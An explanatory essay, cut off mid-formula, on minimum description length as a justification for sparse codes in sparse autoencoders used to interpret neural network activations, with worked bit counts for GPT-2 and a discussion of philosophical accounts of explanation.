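# Minimum description length as a reason for sparsity when neural activations are decomposed into concepts

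## Activations, concept dictionaries and the cost of a description in bits

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers called activations. Each layer of a language model produces one activation for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and many image models produce one for every patch of a picture. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, tries to find out what these numbers represent. A common method rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept that a person can name.

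One argument for describing each activation with only a few directions comes from the minimum description length principle, a statistical rule for choosing the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to send the model and the data. According to this argument, a sum with few terms is a better explanation of the activation because it is a shorter description.

### From neurons to dictionaries

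The simplest way to read an activation is one neuron, or one number in the list, at a time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output towards blue things when a researcher turns it up. It would be fair to call that a neuron for blue. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one concept.

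The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. (A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent.) For example, three features could be stored in two dimensions as arrows from one point, 120 degrees apart. The arrows can't all be perpendicular, so each has a component along the other two, but an observer can still tell which feature is present if only one is. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present. Packing features this way works well only if few of them are present at once.

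Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when there are no more features than neurons, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024. The success of dictionaries does not prove it either, because a dictionary can contain interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

In symbols, let x be an activation with d entries. A dictionary is a fixed set of m directions in the same space, usually with m larger than d. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix D and call each column an atom. A code z is a list of m coefficients, one for each atom, and the aim is

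x ≈ Dz, with few nonzero entries in z.

The number of nonzero entries in a code is its sparsity, or L0. For example, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses a publicly available dictionary for one layer of the language model GPT-2, where x has 768 entries, D has 25,000 atoms, and a code uses about 65 of them. An atom is a column in a matrix produced by an algorithm, and it is not guaranteed to match any feature of the network.

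Older dictionary methods search separately for the best z for every x, which is too slow for the number of activations a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small trained network, the encoder, which computes z from x in one step. A linear decoder, essentially multiplication by D, turns z back into an approximation of x. Ordinary autoencoders compress data by passing it through a middle layer much narrower than the input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that an SAE's middle layer can be wider than the input, and that the restriction is instead on how many of its units are active. The idea is that a single sentence or picture contains very few of the many concepts found across a whole dataset.

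Training the SAE means making the following quantity small on average over many activations:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second contains the L1 norm of the code, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Penalising L0 would be preferable, but L0 does not change as a coefficient shrinks until the coefficient reaches exactly zero. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains networks, therefore cannot use L0 to decide how to adjust the coefficients. It can use L1, which falls whenever a coefficient moves closer to zero. For the code (3, 0, 0.5, 0), L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. Shrinking the 0.5 to 0.1 lowers L1 to 3.1, while L0 stays at 2.

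This substitution has two side effects. L1 also shrinks coefficients that ought to be large, an effect called shrinkage. And training can lower the penalty without making anything sparser, because doubling the length of every atom and halving every coefficient halves L1 but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Practitioners typically prevent this by fixing every atom at length one. A different design, TopK, drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so L0 can never exceed K. In both designs, the level of sparsity is controlled by the researcher, through λ or K, and not learned in training.

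The resulting atoms are often readable. Peng and colleagues cite early SAEs on a small one-layer language model with atoms for "Arabic text" and for citations in scientific papers. But the training objective doesn't measure readability. Ayonrinde and colleagues explain that ratings of how understandable an atom is, whether by people or by language models, are often expensive to collect and can't be optimized by gradient descent, so researchers use sparsity as a proxy. Information theory provides a justification for this proxy.

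### What a message costs

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree in advance on a coding scheme, a table that assigns a string of zeros and ones to every possible message. (Information theorists call this table a code, but here "code" still means the list z.) So that messages can follow one another without separators, no string in the table may be the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition for three messages. The string lengths then obey the Kraft inequality: the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages is at most 1. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so shortening one string would require lengthening at least one other.

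The best scheme for encoding messages with known probabilities uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, apart from rounding. A message with probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10 bits.

Entropy is the average of this cost:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, considers a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. A 1 has probability 0.2 and takes 2.32 bits to encode, and a 0 has probability 0.8 and takes 0.32 bits. The average is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.72 bits per digit, so the whole sequence takes about 7,200 bits. More lopsided odds shorten the message further, and the case for sparse codes starts from this fact. For example, reporting whether an atom is on or off takes only about 0.08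 bits per token if the atom is active on one token in a hundred.

Grünwald uses a counting argument to link short messages to understanding. There are few short strings, so a scheme fixed before seeing the data can shorten only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences by much. The chance of it saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. If the scheme does save a lot, the data almost certainly contain a regularity that it exploits. The scheme must be fixed beforehand because anyone who has already seen the data can invent a table that encodes exactly those data as the string "1".

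A two-part code closes this loophole by also counting the bits needed to describe the model. The sender describes a model H in L(H) bits, and then uses that model to describe the data in L(data | H) bits. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which the sender also has to transmit. For n points, there is always a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through every point and leaves no errors, but its n coefficients take many bits to describe. The total is smallest for a curve between these two, which is fairly simple and fits fairly well.

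The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total of L(H), the length of the model's description, and the length of the data's description given the model. Jorma Rissanen developed it in a series of papers that began in 1978, inspired in part by Kolmogorov's work on the length of computer programs. One weakness is that L(H) depends on the coding scheme. Later theory, which Grünwald calls refined MDL, removes much of this arbitrariness for well-behaved statistical models by designing a single scheme for a whole family of hypotheses. The arbitrariness is harder to remove for neural networks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a two-part code for a network requires rounding its weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms.

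MDL also does not imply that simple models are more likely to be true, although people sometimes assume it does. Grünwald treats the preference for simple models as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Rissanen went somewhat further and did not think that statistics should assume a true distribution behind the data at all. People who train dictionaries often hope for more than a clever strategy, because they want the features that the network really uses.

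Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the two-part code to SAEs. A sender who wants to transmit many activations to a receiver sends the decoder, which contains the dictionary and serves as the model, and a code z for each activation. She sends the decoder only once, but the total number of bits in the codes grows with the number of activations, so with enough data the codes make up nearly the whole message.

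The fit with MDL is imperfect because Grünwald admits only lossless schemes, in which the receiver recovers the data exactly, while an SAE is lossy. Dz only approximates x, and the remaining error is the distortion. A sender could make the scheme lossless, up to rounding, by also transmitting x − Dz. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead fix a tolerance ε and look for the shortest description that stays within it. The tolerance can apply to the reconstruction error or to the change in the language model's prediction loss. Some such limit is necessary because a code of all zeros takes very few bits but conveys almost nothing about x. For the same reason, comparing the description lengths of two dictionaries is informative only if their distortion is about equal.

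### Sparse coding before interpretability

The preference for sparse codes in SAEs comes from research on vision, where the reasons for it were mixed from early on. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relay stations between the sense organs and the brain recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. In Shannon's theory, redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. Barlow likened this recoding to a much older idea of Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson, that concepts and laws of nature order experience and so achieve "economy of thought".

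In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow listed as one of five dogmas that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. Minimizing the number of active neurons differs from minimizing the total number of neurons or the number of bits.

In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) used 55 calibrated natural scenes to measure the kurtosis of different visual codes. Kurtosis is high when most responses are near zero and a few are far from it. It peaked when the code's bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

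Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, then optimised for sparseness directly. They modelled an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions (atoms, in the terms used above) and minimised the squared error plus λ times a cost on the coefficients. The three cost functions they tried, including the absolute value (the L1 penalty), gave qualitatively similar results. After training on 12 × 12 pixel patches from natural scenes, most of the 144 basis functions were small, oriented patterns, each confined to a band of spatial frequencies, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Principal component analysis, the standard method for summarising pairwise correlations, does not produce such patterns. An L1 SAE is close to this scheme, but uses an encoder to compute the coefficients instead of searching for them. Olshausen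 and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied dictionaries with more atoms than input dimensions, the usual case in interpretability.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field argued for sparseness on grounds of efficiency. A coefficient that is nearly always close to zero has lower entropy than one with a bell-shaped distribution of the same variance, so it takes fewer bits to encode. The same sparseness penalty also serves as an assumption about how probable each coefficient value is. By 2004 their emphasis had changed, and *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) names four possible advantages, none of them a lower bit count: more storage in associative memories, explicit structure, easier reading at later stages of processing, and energy savings.

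In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) took back part of his own proposal. In many ways the brain does not look like a device for compression. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has something like a billion neurons. More importantly, Barlow argued that thorough compression typically leads to the opposite of a sparse code. Ten binary neurons can distinguish 1,024 equally likely inputs, with each neuron active for half of them. A code with one neuron per input needs 1,024 neurons, only one of which is active at a time. Both codes carry 10 bits. But an animal that has to learn how often an input occurs can count the firings of its neuron in the second code, whereas in the first every neuron also responds to hundreds of other inputs, which makes estimates of frequency unreliable. Barlow concluded that the best code depends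 enormously on its use. Compression is useful for moving information from one place to another, but often unsuitable for a brain that has to learn from it.

People who interpret networks want codes they can read, but the description-length argument favors sparse codes because they are short to transmit. This leaves open how sparsity relates to explanation. Sparsity may be part of what it means to explain an activation, because brevity is. It may instead be a by-product of brevity, to be given up wherever a denser code is shorter. Or it may be a contingent fact about the networks people happen to train, which no definition of explanation can settle.

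## How a sparse code shortens the description of an activation

A code has more entries than the activation it describes (25,000 compared with 768 in the GPT-2 example). It can still take fewer bits to send, because nearly all of its entries are zero and the sender can skip them. Whether this saves bits overall depends on how many nonzero entries there are and how large a dictionary the receiver needs to decode them.

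### Sending codes instead of activations

In the two-part scheme of Ayonrinde and colleagues, the sender transmits the decoder once and a code for each activation. The receiver doesn't need the encoder, because he never has to compute a code himself. The total cost is

description length = bits for all the codes + bits for the decoder.

In the forum version of the paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this to sending someone programs as source code. The recipient needs a compiler to run them, but one copy works for every program. So for a large dataset, they leave the decoder out of the sum and count only the bits per code.

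Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, go further and assume that the sender and receiver agreed on the SAE in advance, so the decoder adds nothing to the description length even for a small dataset. They also measure the length of a code by its average number of active atoms rather than in bits, so an active atom adds the same length whether the dictionary has a thousand atoms or a billion.

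### The cost of one code

Suppose a code has L0 nonzero coefficients. For each one, the sender has to transmit which atom it belongs to and how large it is. Let D now stand for the number of atoms, as it does in the paper, and no longer for the dictionary matrix. A binary label that picks out one of D atoms takes log₂ D bits, apart from rounding. If each coefficient takes B bits, the whole code takes

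L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The code (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for a dictionary of 8 atoms has two nonzero entries. Each needs B = 7 bits for its value and 3 bits to label its atom, so the two take 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 bits. Sending all eight entries at 7 bits each would take 56 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues present the formula as an approximate upper bound because better schemes exist. Listing the third atom and then the sixth describes the same code as listing them in the reverse order, so the scheme has more than one string for the same code. The sender can avoid this by numbering all the possible sets of L0 atoms and sending the number of the right set. There are (D choose L0) such sets, so the number takes log₂ (D choose L0) bits. For 2 atoms out of 8, there are 28 sets, and identifying one takes 4.8 bits instead of 6.

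Long before anyone applied MDL to SAEs, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) used this scheme in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* to choose the sparsity and dictionary size of image models without tuning either by hand. Their sender first transmits the number of active atoms, which takes log₂ D bits, then an index identifying which atoms are active, one sign bit per coefficient, and the magnitudes. An ordinary SAE needs no sign bits because its coefficients are never negative. In a TopK SAE, the number of active atoms is also usually the same for every token, so the sender doesn't need to transmit it each time.

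Atoms also differ in how often they are active, so a scheme can give shorter labels to the common ones. To score trained SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues measure the entropy of each atom's coefficient over a dataset and add up the entropies. The total accounts for both which atoms are active and how strongly.

The remaining quantity is B. Ayonrinde and colleagues find it by rounding the coefficients more and more coarsely until the loss changes by more than they are willing to accept. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use a formula from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy codes. A coefficient with variance σ² takes

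½ log₂ (σ²/δ) bits

if the receiver can tolerate an error of variance δ, and no bits at all if σ² is smaller than δ. Cutting the tolerated variance to a quarter adds one bit to every active coefficient. So B depends on the error that the researcher accepts, and a figure for description length means little without it.

### GPT-2 worked through

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to the GPT-2 SAE, which has L0 = 65 and D = 25,000. They assume 8-bit coefficients without the sign bit, so B = 7. Since log₂ 25,000 is about 14.6, each active atom costs 21.6 bits, and the code costs

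65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token.

Sending the activation itself at the same 7 bits per number takes 7 × 768 = 5,376 bits. The sparse code is a little over a quarter as long.

About 950 of the 1,405 bits identify the active atoms, and the other 455 encode their strengths. The better schemes shorten the first part. The order of the 65 labels doesn't matter, so numbering the possible sets of active atoms instead of listing labels saves log₂ 65!, or about 302 bits. This reduces the 950 bits to about 647 and the whole code to about 1,100. A scheme based on frequencies needs nearly the same number of bits to identify the active atoms. If every atom is active on 65 tokens in 25,000, encoding whether an atom is active takes an average of 0.026 bits per token, or 652 bits for the whole dictionary. Equal frequencies are the worst case for this scheme, so the code would be shorter for real atoms,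 whose frequencies vary.

The advantage disappears if too many atoms are active. At 21.6 bits per active atom, the code becomes longer than the raw activation at 249 active atoms, when only 1% of its entries are nonzero. With numbered sets, this threshold rises to about 370. Ramírez and Sapiro treat this kind of comparison as a basic sanity check, because a model that doesn't make the data shorter than the raw description has not captured any regularity in them.

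The comparison with the raw activation is rough in two ways. Raw activations can be negative, so they also need a sign bit, which would bring them to 6,144 bits. The second flaw favours the SAE. The SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, while the raw numbers are accurate up to rounding. A dense code allowed the same error would also be shorter than 5,376 bits.

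Fel and colleagues account for unequal errors by including them in the description length. Their code has four parts: the identities of the active atoms, their coefficients, the residual (what the atoms leave unexplained) described to a fixed tolerance, and a share of the dictionary's description length. A dictionary that reconstructs poorly leaves a larger residual, which lengthens the total. They apply this code to an image model, with groups of atoms as well as single ones, and the part that identifies what is active is the longest of the four.

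Description lengths vary widely among more recent dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models with between about 16,000 and a million atoms and target L0 values between 10 and 150. With B = 7, the code takes about 210 bits per token at the narrowest and sparsest setting, and about 4,050 at the widest and densest. The raw activations differ in length between Gemma models, so neither figure is good or bad by itself.

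### A code sent between two models

The protocol is usually a thought experiment, since activations rarely need to be sent anywhere. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, tried it on a real channel, where two models that handle both images and text send each other activations, which are lists of numbers, instead of sentences. Each message has 1,026 positions with 512 numbers at each, stored at 32 bits per number, so it takes up 2,052 kilobytes whatever it contains.

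Wu and Zhu trained an SAE with 4,096 atoms on these messages and kept 4 active atoms at each position. For each active atom, the sender transmits a 16-bit label and a 16-bit coefficient. This is the L0 × (B + log₂ D) scheme with 4 bits of padding in each label, since 12 bits are enough to identify one of 4,096 atoms. Each position takes 4 × 32 = 128 bits instead of 16,384, so the message shrinks by a factor of 128, to 16 kilobytes. In a single run, the receiving model averaged 49.77% accuracy on seven tasks with the reconstructed messages and 49.85% with the originals.

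Not all of this saving comes from sparsity, as Wu and Zhu warn. Some of it comes from storing numbers at 16 bits instead of 32. More importantly, only 18 of the 1,026 positions carry the content of the message. Sending just those 18 in full, at 16 bits per number, would take 18 kilobytes and need no dictionary. Wu and Zhu did not test whether the receiver could rebuild the rest of the message from those positions, but 18 kilobytes is close enough to the size of the sparse code that the factor of 128 is weak evidence for sparse codes in particular.

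In the version with 16 active atoms per position, the SAE also only ever used 50 of its 4,096 atoms. A label for one of 50 atoms takes less than 6 bits, so the bound, which treats all 4,096 atoms as equally likely, overstates the number of bits needed to identify the active atoms.

### Why fewer active atoms means more atoms

L0 can fall without the SAE finding better concepts, so the SAE with the lowest L0 is not necessarily the best, even though each active atom adds to the length of the code. Wherever two atoms are often active together, a researcher can add a new atom equal to their sum. The code then uses one atom instead of two, so L0 falls while the error stays the same. L0 does not count the extra atom in the dictionary.

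Suppose every activation is the sum of five parts, each of which takes one of ten forms. A dictionary with one atom for each form of each part has 50 atoms, 5 of which are active at a time. A dictionary with one atom for each combination has 100,000 atoms, only 1 of which is active at a time. The second dictionary is five times better by L0, but it does not represent the five parts separately, and a person would have to study 100,000 atoms to learn what the first dictionary shows in 50.

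Leaving coefficients aside, the two codes are equally long. If the sender and receiver know that each part takes exactly one form, naming the five forms takes 5 × log₂ 10, or about 16.6 bits. Naming one combination out of 100,000 also takes about 16.6 bits. The total description lengths differ only because the dictionary of combinations is 2,000 times larger than the dictionary of forms.

If atoms keep being merged, the dictionary ends up with one atom for every activation in the dataset. L0 is then 1 and the error is zero, but on new data such an SAE can only look up the most similar stored example, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that minimizing L0 leads to this if nothing limits the width of the dictionary. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the atoms of the sparsest SAEs came to resemble whole digits from the dataset. In practice researchers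 prevent this by fixing the width before training, as McDougall and colleagues did, but they still have to decide how wide the dictionary should be, and they can't use L0 to decide.

The bound L0 × (B + log₂ D) penalises the dictionary's width, D, only lightly, because it depends on the logarithm of D. Going from 16,000 atoms to a million makes the dictionary about 64 times larger but adds only about 6 bits to each label. With B = 7, a code with 100 active atoms from the small dictionary takes about 2,100 bits. The large dictionary gives a shorter code if it can reach the same error with 77 active atoms or fewer.

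### One atom for every possible text

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use the bound to argue against the memorising dictionary. The GPT-2 SAE's training sequences were 128 tokens long, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences. Ayonrinde and colleagues give each sequence its own atom, set L0 to 1, and report a description length of 13,993 bits per token. That would make the memorising dictionary's description the longest of their three cases, well above the 5,376 bits of the raw activation.

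The figure is wrong by Ayonrinde and colleagues' own formula. A label for one of 50,257¹²⁸ atoms takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the coefficient, which gives 2,006, but the printed figure is 7 × 1,999. A reader of the forum version also arrived at 1,999 and asked about the difference. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they had multiplied by the 7 bits of a coefficient, and that even the smaller number exceeds the 1,405 bits of the ordinary SAE.

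The reply is right about the ordinary SAE, which still has the shortest code of the three. The order of the other two changes, however:

| Description of one GPT-2 activation | Active atoms | Bits as printed | Bits by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE with 25,000 atoms | 65 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | – | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One atom per possible sequence | 1 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

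A dictionary that memorises an entry for every possible text is a lookup table, and it captures no regularity in the activations. It still appears to give a much shorter description than the raw activation, so something is wrong with that result.

The example also overstates how many bits memorising takes. The paper describes a dictionary with one atom for each activation in the dataset, but then counts every possible sequence of 128 tokens, a 602-digit number far larger than any dataset. For 300 million tokens of text, the dictionary needs only 300 million atoms, and a label takes 28 bits. The sender doesn't need a coefficient, because each atom is already the activation. This dictionary therefore uses about one-fiftieth as many bits per token as the ordinary SAE. A code with one active atom takes fewer than 1,405 bits until the dictionary has 2¹³⁹⁸ atoms.

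The memorising dictionary fails because of its size, which the count of bits per token leaves out. The receiver needs all 300 million atoms, and each atom has 768 entries. At 7 bits per entry, an atom takes 5,376 bits, the same as the activation it copies. Adding the label brings the total to 5,404 bits per token, slightly more than sending the raw activations with no dictionary.

The decoder was left out because its description length is fixed, while the codes take more bits as the data grow. This is true of a dictionary of 25,000 atoms, but not of one that gains an atom with every new activation, because its description length grows as fast as the data. The argument from description length therefore rules out memorising only if the total includes the dictionary's description length.

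### The dictionary's share of each token

The number of bits a fixed-size dictionary adds per activation depends on how many activations share it. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers. According to Ramírez and Sapiro, the best rounding step for these numbers is about 1/√N when the atoms are estimated from N samples, because more samples determine the numbers more precisely and finer digits would only record noise. This step requires ½ log₂ N bits per number. Fel and colleagues also use ½ log₂ N bits per number, and they divide the dictionary's total by N to get each token's share.

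For the GPT-2 dictionary, this rule gives the following costs:

| Tokens sent (N) | Dictionary, bits per token | Code, bits per token | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 12,756 | 1,405 | 14,161 |
| 100,000 | 1,595 | 1,405 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 191 | 1,405 | 1,596 |
| 10 million | 22 | 1,405 | 1,427 |
| 300 million | 0.9 | 1,405 | 1,406 |

With 10,000 tokens, the dictionary makes up nine tenths of the message, and sending the raw activations would make the message much shorter. The SAE becomes the shorter description at roughly 37,000 tokens. By 10 million tokens the dictionary adds less than 2%, so Ayonrinde and colleagues are right to ignore it.

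The same sum applies to messages between two models. Wu and Zhu's figure of 16 kilobytes excludes the decoder. At 32 bits per number, the decoder takes about 8,200 kilobytes, as much as four of the original messages. If the models had to exchange it first, they would start saving data overall with the fifth message.

Ramírez and Sapiro also use a code that describes a dictionary of smooth atoms in fewer bits than a noisy dictionary of the same size. Their atoms are small image patches, which tend to be smooth, so the receiver can predict each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left, and the sender only has to transmit the corrections. There is no obvious way to do the same for GPT-2, because neighbouring entries of an activation have no special relation to each other.

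SAEs are usually trained to minimize squared error plus an L1 penalty, and the penalty is the same whether the same few atoms are active on every token or different atoms are active each time. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a third term, which takes each atom's largest coefficient anywhere in the dataset and sums these over all atoms. An atom that is never active adds nothing to this sum, and an atom that has already been active on one token adds nothing more when it is used again at the same strength or less. Training with this term therefore favours reusing atoms over introducing new ones. In terms of description length, the squared error stands for the residual, the L1 penalty for the codes, and the added term for the dictionary.

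How strict the dictionary term should be depends on N, which for a language model is largely the researcher's choice, since the model can always be run on more text. An extra atom for GPT-2 adds 5,376 bits to the message, even at 7 bits per entry. It can save at most 1,405 bits, the length of one token's code, on each token where it is active, so it must be active on at least four tokens to shorten the message. A combination of features that appears once in a million tokens is therefore too rare to justify its own atom in a dataset of a million tokens, but it can justify one in a dataset of a billion, where it appears about a thousand times. As a result, the dictionary with the shortest total description tends to get wider as the researcher collects more data, even though the network hasn't changed.

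## The view that brevity is part of what an explanation is

On this view, an explanation is by definition something that one person can give to another. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a decomposition that nobody can state briefly does not explain the activation, however accurate it is. Codes should be sparse because a person can take in a sum of a few terms but not of thousands. This definition also makes it less odd that the best width for a dictionary describing a network depends on how much text a researcher collects.

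This position is a reconstruction that combines philosophical accounts of explanation and understanding with an argument about working memory from Ayonrinde and colleagues. No author discussed here defends it in exactly this form.

### Explaining more with less

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that the essence of scientific explanation is reducing the number of facts people have to accept without explanation. If the kinetic theory of gases derived only one gas law from the mechanics of molecules, it would just replace one brute fact with another. But the same mechanics also yields Graham's law of diffusion and the specific heats of gases, so people have to accept one unexplained fact instead of three. Friedman holds that a world with fewer independent facts is, other things equal, easier to comprehend.

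Facts are hard to count, because joining four laws with "and" produces a single sentence without adding to anyone's understanding. Friedman counts statements separately if there are grounds for accepting one that are not also grounds for accepting the other, so the joined sentence still counts as four. Merging atoms in a dictionary likewise reduces the count without adding understanding, and L0 includes no test like Friedman's to detect this.

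Friedman also calls scientific understanding global rather than local, because it reduces the total stock of unexplained facts, not the number of facts cited in any one explanation. The nearest thing to that stock in an SAE is the whole dictionary, whereas L0 counts the atoms used for one activation. Widening the dictionary often lowers L0, but it adds to the total number of atoms. Applied to dictionaries, Friedman's account therefore gives at least as much reason to want few atoms in total as to want few active at once.

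An example from Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989) fits the definitional view better. Over a century, about 104 boys are born in a city for every 100 girls. The complete causal history of this ratio includes vast numbers of details about sperm, eggs and pregnancies, but someone asking why the ratio holds doesn't want them. It is enough to say that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of each sex at reproductive age, and that more males die before reaching it. A list of every multiplication in a neural network seems just as unhelpful. But Kitcher objects to the causal history because it misses a general regularity, not because it is long, and he leaves open whether a theory of explanation should exclude such detailed accounts.

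Kitcher's theory measures how well a set of argument patterns unifies what people know. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) summarises the theory as saying that a set does better if it has few patterns, yields many conclusions, and uses patterns too strict to derive just anything. Gijsbers shows that for any set of patterns there is another that unifies equally well but derives each conclusion from itself. A rival theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoids this problem by also counting the facts that serve as premises. The memorising dictionary has the same problem, since it explains each activation by a stored copy, and adding the dictionary's bits to the total fixes it in much the same way.

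Gijsbers has a more basic objection, which applies even without the cheat. Given the position of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Only the first calculation explains anything, and Gijsbers argues that unification cannot account for the difference. He concludes that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation, and that it matters only as a reason for believing a theory. The objection also applies to activations, because a few atoms may reconstruct an activation well even if the network's later layers don't use them, and one cannot detect this from the brevity of the code.

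### Understanding and the size of a mind

Among philosophers, Wilkenfeld (2019) comes closest to the definitional view, in *Understanding as Compression*. He proposes that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description length. He takes his measure of length from Grünwald's two-part code, but goes further than Grünwald by treating the link between compression and understanding as a truth about what the word "understanding" means.

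Wilkenfeld's main example is a student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic before an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. A trained logician stores much less, perhaps the general strategy and the rules of the system, and works out the rest when she needs it. Wilkenfeld also argues that understanding is a mental state, so when we say that someone understands, we can't be attributing to her a state too complicated for her mind. If the world is more complicated than a mind can hold, understanding has to simplify it.

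This supports the claim that if nobody can hold something in mind, nobody understands it. The definitional view needs two more steps, which Wilkenfeld does not take. It has to connect understanding to explanation, perhaps by defining an explanation as whatever conveys understanding. It also has to replace degrees of understanding with a cut-off. Wilkenfeld allows that his six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why he is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, although she has compressed nothing. His spouse, who knows what meetings are like, understands more.

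Wilkenfeld's account also makes brevity depend on the kind of mind involved. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that this system is more unified but much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people can only memorise such a system by brute force, so for them it compresses nothing. The relevant length for him is therefore the length for a human being, which may differ from the number of bits under a convenient coding scheme.

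Applying this to SAEs raises a further difficulty. For Wilkenfeld, understanding depends on what a person has in her own head, including the means of unpacking it. He says someone who only knows which button to press to get a prediction understands very little. A researcher who looks up 65 labels in a catalogue of 25,000 is in a somewhat similar position, because although the code is short, most of what she needs to make sense of it is in the catalogue.

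### A virtue or a condition

The interpretability researchers who have written most about explanation do not make brevity a condition of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow Wilkenfeld in linking understanding to compression, and say that observations with no regularities cannot be understood. But they add that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original file. In their view, only compressions that help people understand are explanations.

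They set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, none of which concerns length. The explanation must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace an unbroken chain from cause to effect, and make predictions that could turn out false.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) considers the full record of a network's calculations, which can be written out for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this record as a valid explanation because it meets all four conditions, but they deny that it is a good one, mainly because it is no simpler than the network. On the definitional view, the record would not be an explanation at all.

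The disagreement is partly about how to define "explanation", but it also has practical consequences. Researchers can trade brevity for accuracy if brevity is a virtue of explanations, but if it is a condition for being one, no gain in accuracy can make up for excessive length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that guarantees about a safety-critical system may require a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. A fixed limit on length would rule out the precise explanation even when it is needed.

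Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value simplicity for a different reason than the definitional view does. They count it as an explanatory virtue, which they define as a reliable sign that an explanation is true. This is close to the role that Gijsbers leaves for unification, and it goes beyond Grünwald, who treats the preference for short descriptions as a strategy. On their view, a simple explanation would be more likely to be true even for a reader with unlimited working memory.

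Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three forms of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The L0 of an SAE measures parsimony, which they rate as a weak form of simplicity because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a very intricate entity counts the same as a trivial one. This objection resembles Friedman's problem with counting laws.

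MDL reappears in another of their virtues, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

log P(data | E) − k(E),

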